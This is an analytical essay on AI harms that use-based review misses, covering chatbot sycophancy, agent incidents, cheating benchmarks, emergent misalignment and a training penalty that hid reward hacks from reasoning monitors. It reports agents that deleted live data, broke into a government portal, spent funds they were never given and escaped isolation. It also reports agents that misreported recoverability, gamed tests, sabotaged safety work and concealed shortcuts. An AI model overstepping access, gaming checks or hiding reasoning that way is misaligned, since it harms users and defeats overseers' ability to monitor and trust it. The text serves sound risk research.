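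OpenAI also did not use a test for sycophancy that could be compared with the testers' hunch. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If OpenAI had used such a test, its results might have agreed with the testers.

### A risk that already had a name

OpenAI wrote after the episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The company may have been surprised by that growth, but it already knew about the danger.

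In 2020, OpenAI staff debated whether to keep supplying its technology to Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Some users depended on their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

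Weidinger and colleagues warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) that people who treat a chatbot as human-like may trust it too much or use it unsafely. In their example, an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. They also warned that companies could use what people reveal in conversation to build addictive products.

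Weidinger and colleagues labelled misinformation an "observed" risk and overreliance an "anticipated" one that needed more study. Overreliance kept the "anticipated" label in a later version of their taxonomy, which Slattery and colleagues used as a starting point for the MIT repository. The label was fair for 2021, when there was little research on overreliance and ChatGPT didn't exist, but it also made it easy to put off dealing with the risk. Years later, overreliance and loss of human control together made up only 0.6% of the risks that developers mentioned in their model cards.

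The 2021 paper also cites research in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew the chatbots weren't human. Telling users that they are dealing with a machine, as the AI Act requires, may therefore do little to stop them from becoming attached to it.

By August 2024, OpenAI had seen early signs of possible emotional reliance on GPT-4o, the model it later made too sycophantic. The *GPT-4o system card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes testers who used language that suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign but called for further study. It also noted that social relationships with an AI might help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

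Two months before the April update, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had more direct evidence in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*. They examined 344 chat logs, 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, and 153 incidents, and listed emotional dependency, addiction and withdrawal from real relationships among 84 risks to young people. The study shows that these problems occur, but it does not show how often, because the chat logs came from only 11 people.

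Practitioners had therefore foreseen this risk but discounted it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance when it released the April update but, by its own account, their work was not yet part of its pre-launch checks. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025.

### After the rollback

The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too eager to please. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the restored version, which dated from March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at maths, science and coding.

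The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The April update alone can't explain Raine's case, because those conversations began in March. The Times's cases also can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

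A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The researchers had wondered whether a more human-sounding voice would be harmful, but it made no difference. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

OpenAI's later models seem safer. In October 2025, the company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of inadequate replies by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult cases found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply had one correct verdict, they could be right at most about 86% to 89% of the time on average, so even specialists'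 verdicts are an imperfect standard for judging these conversations.

Making a chatbot safer can also make it less appealing to users. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Lambert had reported in May that people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading labs weren't thinking about user retention at all. Both reports could be true, since the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide which version to release.

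The tests have begun to cover more than single answers and emergencies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, also covers ordinary problems such as stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI said most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies.

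The lawsuits have multiplied. In early 2026, a California court combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Florida became the first US state to sue the company that month, and eight more states sued on 14 October, when there were already dozens of private suits (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and other plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

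The eight states are suing under general consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and misled people about its safety, and they want courts to impose penalties and order changes to the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

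The states also allege that the harms were foreseeable. The Replika debate and the 2024 system card support that claim, at least for emotional reliance. Proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death is harder, because a court would have to judge what the person would have done without it.

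## Harm from AI systems that act on their own

A chatbot causes harm through the person who reads its answers, while an agent can do damage directly because it takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Reviewers who triage AI systems by use still start from the purpose, but an agent's purpose covers little of what they need to know.

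### One errand, four levels of access

Suppose a housing association asks an agent to "tidy up this project folder". The folder holds 400 files about home repairs, including old drafts, duplicate photos and a file called "temp_2024". The use would go on a review form as "file organisation", and hardly anyone would flag it. But the association's booking system reads temp_2024 every night to get the list of tenants waiting for a plumber.

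Say there is a 2% chance that the agent mistakes temp_2024 for rubbish. The cost of that mistake depends on the agent's access:

| What the agent can do | Result of the mistake | Cost | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the folder | A bad suggestion in a list | €0 | €0 |
| Change a copy of the folder | A file missing from the copy | €20 | €0.40 |
| Change the live folder but not the backups | A day's repair requests lost | €3,000 | €60 |
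| Change the live folder and the backups | All open repair requests lost | €400,000 | €8,000 |

The use and the mistake are the same in every row. If a full review costs €5,000 and reliably prevents the harm, as in the earlier example, it pays for itself on a single run only in the bottom row. In the row above, it pays for itself if the association plans to run the agent at least 84 times.

Even read-only access can be dangerous if the agent can also send information elsewhere. An agent that looks up a supplier online might paste a tenant's address into the search. Fortune (2026) reported a similar case that year, in which OpenAI's agents visited one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, writing their queries about FBI crime data and a user's access key into a log that anyone could see.

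The wording of a request affects how likely an agent is to delete something it shouldn't. "Tidy up" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete anything. A new employee would probably ask before throwing out a colleague's file, but an agent may not. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from people who used agents. The most common category, at 43%, was overeagerness, and 17% of the complaints involved destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints. A language model sorted them and rated about 79% as causing no real damage or only a recoverable loss.

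Errors also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than this, but a correction can also make things worse. Suppose the agent deletes temp_2024, sees the booking system fail, and creates an empty file with the same name to clear the error. The booking system starts working again, and that night the backup software saves the empty file over the good copy. The association ends up in the bottom row even though the agent had no access to the backups.

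### Deleted databases and a gym class

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary English. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build a business app when it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin, who described the episode on X, had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. Afterwards the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate live databases from those used for development.

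A reviewer who knew only that someone wanted help writing an app would have had no reason to flag the request. Better wording wouldn't have solved the problem, because Lemkin's instruction was already clear and an instruction only makes a bad action less likely. Masad responded by changing what the agent could access.

Separating live data matters for other companies' agents too. Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.6 deleted a company's live database and its backups, apparently while trying to resolve a technical error. People buy coding agents to fix errors, so this use would not have worried a reviewer any more than Lemkin's would have.

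Most people would consider booking a gym class a safe use of AI. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had booked classes further ahead than a gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the change. A reviewer would have passed this use, perhaps rightly, since a missed gym class is a small harm. If the same assistant had managed a hospital's waiting list, the reviewer would have had good reason to look closer based on the use alone. A reviewer can therefore learn something from an agent's purpose about how bad a mistake could be, but very little about how likely the agent is to make one.

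Sometimes an agent's intended purpose is misleading even about the size of the harm it could cause. Agentrisk (2026), a small public list of agent failures, includes an agent that sent $250,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet instead of $4. A reviewer who pictured $4 payments would have thought the stakes trivial, but the agent could lose everything in the wallet.

### Research tasks that turned into break-ins

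By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June, and that months went by before the company found them or made them public. The number is a minimum, since outsiders learn only of cases a company finds and publishes.

Some of the assigned tasks were ordinary. In one of the four cases OpenAI added that week, an agent doing research got around a government website's block on its request and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although the question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in its written reasoning. In another, an agent looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them. OpenAI marked both cases "critical". A reviewer would almost certainly have approved both tasks, because looking things up is one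 of the most common uses of AI.

A third agent needed to make a payment to complete a test. It found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and paid from that wallet, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the 26 June payment in September. A reviewer might have flagged this task if the description mentioned cryptocurrency, but probably because they worried about fraud by users.

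In September, OpenAI published six cases from the training and testing of unreleased models. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the agents hid errors, misused login details and moved files online, among other things. Triage by use could easily miss such cases, since a model that nobody outside the company can use yet may have no intended use to classify.

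The best-documented breach began with a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server.

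Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the portal holds non-sensitive information. The direct harm was therefore small, but the response was slow. OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs the portal first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable".

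A reviewer would not have flagged the task "research medical spending." To see the danger, the reviewer would have needed to know that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and could reach the live internet.

The Medicare breach also shows a limit to the housing association's table. The agent had no permission to write files on a government server but gained that access by exploiting a flaw, so a list of its permissions would have understated what it could do. A reviewer assessing an agent that is good at hacking has to consider every system it can connect to, including those it has no right to enter. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which works even if a model ignores a website's rules.

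How dangerous a use is also depends on whether anyone monitors the agent. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. The Medicare agent's activity went unnoticed for weeks. The same research would have been less dangerous if someone had been checking the agent's actions as it worked.

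At least one major incident started from a use that sounds dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Most reviewers would have flagged a hacking test, but they might still have approved it because the environment was supposed to be offline. In that case, they would have misjudged what the agents could reach.

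### The same tasks with different models

If the use determined the risk, different models given the same tasks would misbehave about equally often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes roughly this experiment, with 20 models acting as agents in the same 25 scenarios. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating can mean tampering with the software that scores the task, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

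Faisal describes a scenario resembling the housing association's errand, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
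| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 1,000 runs, these rates would mean about eight cases of cheating with the best model and 628 with the worst. A reviewer who judged only by use would have to give both the same rating. Even the best compromise, a 31.8% chance of cheating, would be wrong by 31 percentage points for each.

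Knowing the supplier doesn't help much, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. An approval can therefore go out of date when a company switches to a cheaper model from the same supplier, even though the "use" entry on the review form stays the same.

The exact scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far larger. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

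The results show that risk depends on more than use, but use may still matter. Each score averages 25 scenarios, so a model with a middling score might cheat constantly in some and never in others. Cheating rates also don't measure harm. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs but can only read files may do less damage than one that cheats in 0.8% of runs and can delete a company's backups. A company that ran the best model 10,000 times a week could still expect about 80 cheating runs a week if its tasks were like Gray Swan's.

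Practitioner intuitions about which AI uses are dangerous may not be reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Those models predate the best ones in Gray Swan's table, so newer models may do better. But a low score on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how a model behaves on hacking tasks.

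Small changes in the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier version of Astra than the one in the table that it was taking a test of "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition stating that the model had to rely on its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain the change. Hoang argues that an agent trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. If so, the results of the first 20 games reflect a misunderstanding caused by the vague request.

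Lemkin found that clear instructions don't always work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under stricter instructions, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Some of the cheating also changed from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so someone who watched only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

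Counting the cheating is difficult too. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of successful runs under the basic instructions involved cheating, whereas an earlier US government audit of logs from the hacking test Cybench had found it in 0.3%. The figures have different denominators and come from different models, but the gap is still striking. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language models can be unreliable judges of cheating. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

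### Warnings about agents

Practitioners did foresee some of these harms. In March and April 2025, about three months before the Replit deletion, Gray Swan and the British institute ran a public contest to make agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) reported that 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, across 22 models and 44 harmful target behaviours. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), published that August, treated an agent's tools and access as possible causes of incidents, and described an agent that had remote access to a computer and left it unusable. In December, Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025) warned that agents under attack could post passwords on social media or erase a user's files.

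When the Australian Signals Directorate commented on the gym case, it cited its earlier guidance on agents, in which it had warned that they may find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal. Removing a rival from a waiting list fits that description quite well.

These warnings are good evidence that some security specialists understood the danger, but several of them concerned a different cause of harm. The contest measured how agents respond to people trying to make them misbehave, and Zou was also describing attacks. Nobody was attacking Replit's agent when it deleted the database, and the Medicare agent was doing research for its own developer. A company that took the 2025 warnings seriously might have defended only against attackers.

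A reviewer who wants the "safest" model still has to decide which danger to worry about, because models rank differently on different dangers. Gray Swan also tests how well models resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's took the top seven places on cheating.

There is less evidence that ordinary developers and buyers shared the specialists' concern. None of the eight concerns in Gao and colleagues' survey of practitioners was about actions an agent might take. The model cards that Rao and colleagues examined rarely mentioned loss of human control. Neither finding is strong evidence that developers and buyers were unconcerned, because the survey built on interviews about adapting other people's models, and the cards date from July 2024, when far fewer people used agents.

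OpenAI is a clearer case, because it knew that its models could misbehave and was publishing research about it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, "largely as a research question". It added that misalignment had begun to cause new kinds of real-world impact in 2026. OpenAI had thought of the risk but seems to have discounted it, since it let agents without the usual safeguards reach the live internet while they trained or took tests.

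Academic risk researchers had given far more attention to AI that pursues its own goals, although the incident records of January 2025 contained almost no cases of it. A practitioner checking those records then could reasonably have dismissed this concern as science fiction. The incidents of 2026 make that view harder to defend, though they only partly match what the researchers described. The Medicare agent broke into a government server to try to answer a question about medical spending, but it had no evident goal of its own.

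## Harmful behavior that training produces unexpectedly

A housing association that wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions may fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, such as 1,000 good replies from its own staff. The training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers resemble the examples. A reviewer would check the chatbot's purpose and perhaps read some of the replies. Both checks could miss a problem, because fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover.

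### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In early 2025, a team that included researcher Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without disclosing it. The resulting model sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many areas after training on data that had a narrow flaw or looked harmless.

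In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says the misalignment went away when his team removed the security flaws from the code. It also mostly went away when the code still had flaws but the user had asked for them, for example to study them in a computer security class. Flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples is tricking someone who trusts it.

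Evans tentatively suggests that training changes the character of the assistant the model simulates. An assistant that is malicious only when writing Python would fit the training examples, but the text that models first learn from contains few such characters. A generally bad assistant also fits the examples and is easier for the model to learn.

The training changes only some of the model's answers, and the same model can give both a good answer and a terrible one to the same question. If 5% of its answers were bad, a reviewer who tried ten questions would have about a 60% chance of seeing no bad answers.

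The original experiment was artificial, but Anthropic found the same effect in a more realistic one. It trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which the model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and also developed bad behaviour unrelated to the tasks. When researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work.

Evans also describes a case of accidental misalignment. AI companies keep internal models that answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff can measure the models' dangerous abilities. Some of Anthropic's turned out to be somewhat misaligned. A reviewer would have seen that such a model was dangerous, but would probably have worried about what a user might ask it to do rather than about the model's own misalignment.

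### Unpopular tastes in music

A careful reviewer might reject training data full of insecure code but would find it much harder to object to a taste in music. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from a dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences, in which a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes and the assistant says it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos".

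Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on data of this kind and then asked it unrelated questions. They counted 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. The figure was 4.52% after training on crude but harmless answers about excrement.

Sometimes the problem is visible only in the whole dataset. Evans's team assembled 90 facts, such as a favourite composer, that were each harmless but together matched Hitler's biography. Domingues and colleagues list such data among the known causes of emergent misalignment. Someone who approved the facts one at a time could have missed the match, just as a reviewer who reads a year of chatbot replies one at a time could miss a pattern across them.

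Ordinary data seems much safer. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 datasets that cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. The housing association's 1,000 ordinary replies would therefore probably be fine, unless they shared an oddity that nobody at the association noticed.

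### How strong is the evidence?

Gupta and colleagues present their result as a reason for caution about the whole field. If training on recorder solos can produce a misalignment rate of nearly 6%, then a similar rate after training on bad medical advice doesn't show that the model became misaligned because the advice was bad. Any unusual training might undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

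The rates are also unstable. Researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers, and when Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether borderline scores counted. Many studies use about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten. Models with nearly the same overall rate can also misbehave in quite different ways, as Domingues and colleagues found when they scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately.

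It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Stopping the training early avoided the effect in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate was well under 1%. But Li and colleagues produced strong effects in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, partly by training them on bad medical and financial advice instead of code.

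The effect looks real, since several teams have produced it with different data and models. But a practitioner can't apply a percentage from one of these papers to their own project.

### Did anyone expect it?

Before publishing the original result, Evans's team described the experiment to people and asked them to predict what would happen. Evans calls this "a little survey" and says respondents didn't expect the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the respondents as experts who found the result highly unexpected. The survey is rare direct evidence about human intuition in this area, but it covers only one experiment, and researchers are more likely to run such a survey when a result has already surprised them. The respondents also weren't selected for professional experience reviewing AI systems.

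A better test would use many datasets, including harmless ones, and score the predictions. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Alignment Forecasting*, but they gave it to AI systems instead of people.

### Predicting the failure from the data

Each question in the test combines a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on the data will make that failure more common. Chen and colleagues made more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

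Ten of the datasets each contained 1,000 examples of one kind of bad behaviour, written to evade a safety monitor. Six contained ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 came from real training data, and most of these had bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

Chen and colleagues trained the models, then gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. Each question had four answers, one of them bad. In one question on sycophancy, a user proposes to put their entire savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer praises the idea. They counted a failure as having appeared if the model chose bad answers more often than before training, and the increase was both statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless training.

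The final test had 426 cases, all involving the five most capable models and datasets that Chen and colleagues had held back. The failure appeared in about 22% of them. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
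|---|---|---|
| The model about to be trained, predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 | |
| Best leading AI model reading the data directly (Opus 4.6) | 0.653 | |
| Open model trained on the outcomes of earlier cases | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four extra signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Formula combining the same four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The leading AI models that read the data directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so most were close to guessing. In a version of the test where the failure appeared in exactly half the cases, Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and the formula 69.7%.

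The formula uses four signals, all available before training:

- The base rate is how often this type of failure appeared in earlier training runs on other data and weaker models.
- Coherence is how consistently the data pushes a model towards this type of failure. An AI system searches the dataset and writes a report on any bad patterns, and a second step scores the report.
- Breadth is the highest coherence score the dataset gets for any type of failure, including types the question didn't ask about.
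- Susceptibility is how often the model chose the bad answers before the training.

Chen and colleagues combined them by logistic regression, which has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁ × base rate + w₂ × coherence + w₃ × breadth + w₄ × susceptibility,

where p is the probability of the failure and the weights w come from fitting the formula to earlier cases.

The formula relies almost entirely on breadth. Suppose the question is whether training a model on flattering business advice will make it deceptive. A reader who searches the data for lies finds few and predicts no change. But the flattery is consistent, so the breadth score is high, and the formula raises the probability of deception as well. Across datasets, breadth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure types that appeared. Searching a dataset for a particular failure may therefore be the wrong way to predict whether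 training on it will cause that failure.

The comparison slightly favored the formula, which was developed using feedback from earlier outcomes, while the leading models had no such feedback. They were also given only 100 examples from each dataset, whereas the system behind the formula could search all 1,000 and usually sampled 100 to 200. But feedback alone wasn't enough to match the formula, since the open model trained on the same earlier outcomes reached only 0.682.

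With the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol could rank cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were poor. Giving every case a 22% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.172, better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.206. A company that acted on the model's probabilities could easily scrap good data or keep bad data.

The result shows that the task is hard to do by inspection, but it doesn't measure human skill, because all of these forecasters were AI systems. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI matched or beat people at forecasting, which is some reason to doubt that a typical practitioner would do much better than Opus 4.6. An engineer who had fine-tuned hundreds of models and checked each one afterwards might do much better, but nobody has asked one these questions.

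The formula's success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to conversation. When Chen and colleagues used its forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real chat data, the trained models usually did better on those questions, but in simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. They also tested only small fine-tuning datasets and failures that someone had already thought of.

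### Must intuition fail on new harms?

Emergent misalignment seems to support a general argument against relying on intuition:

1. Intuition works by recognising cues that have gone with known outcomes before.
2. When a harm is new, nobody has seen which cues go with it.
3. So nobody can recognise a new harm in advance by intuition.
4. Training keeps producing new harms.
5. So practitioners' intuitions must fail on the harms that training produces.

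The first premise is Simon's account of skilled intuition, which Kahneman and Klein share. The account is sound for skilled judgment, but a reviewer can flag the right thing without being skilled at predicting the outcome. Someone who simply dislikes training an assistant to trick people would have rejected the insecure code without suspecting that the model might go on to praise Nazis. That crude rule would have prevented the harm, although it would not have excluded the recorder solos.

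The second premise depends on what "new" means. AI researchers often call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews a long dispute over whether such jumps are real or come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its success on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Researchers who tracked only whole-task success would see a sudden leap that they could have predicted from accuracy on single steps. Berti and colleagues conclude that better measures smooth out some of the jumps but not all, so a surprise can result from what researchers were measuring.

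Li and colleagues make a similar case about emergent misalignment. Before the harmful training, they recorded the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers, as the models processed 822 questions from real chatbot users. They did the same for the training data and calculated how far each question lay from the data's average. Then they trained the models and had GPT-5.4 rate how "evil" their answers to the questions were. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil its answer tended to be rated. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the training.

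That correlation probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the layer of each model where the pattern was strongest, though it also appeared in many other layers. More importantly, they started with datasets known to cause misalignment. Their method predicts where a model will misbehave if training goes wrong, but it doesn't predict whether training will go wrong, as Chen and colleagues' formula does.

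Together, the two studies show that a result can surprise experts and still be predictable. They don't show that someone could predict it intuitively from reading the data, because the useful cues, such as distances inside a model, are not ones a reader would naturally notice. Li and colleagues also converted some datasets from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same, and this reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A reviewer who judged the data by its meaning would have given both versions the same rating.

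The fourth premise is true only for a while, because a harm stops being new once people have described it. Practitioners can now know that narrow training sometimes has broad effects, but this may not help them much with a particular dataset. Fable 5 came out more than a year after the original finding, so it had probably learned about emergent misalignment in training, and it still did no better than guessing.

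Unaided readers will probably do badly at predicting these failures, especially the first time a kind of failure appears, but the remaining argument doesn't establish that they must fail. Good prediction also doesn't require an agreed explanation. Li and colleagues reject the idea that training gives a model an evil persona, partly because models told to play an evil character don't show the same link with distance. Yet the breadth signal that Chen and colleagues based on the persona idea still worked.

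### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training error at Google. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, which is scoring well on a training task without doing it properly, had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning.

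Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the penalty's effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by reading its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

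Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them in its written reasoning. If shortcuts increased in line with the signs of hacking, it would take 126 by the end and not mention 46. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would then miss about four times as many as before. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

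The direction of the effect follows from the scoring. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut loses 0.5 points. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than the honest attempt, while one it doesn't mention earns the full point. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Google's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so someone had foreseen this risk. The penalty was applied to the reasoning by mistake, and a reviewer could have caught this only by checking how the training was set up, not by considering the model's intended use.

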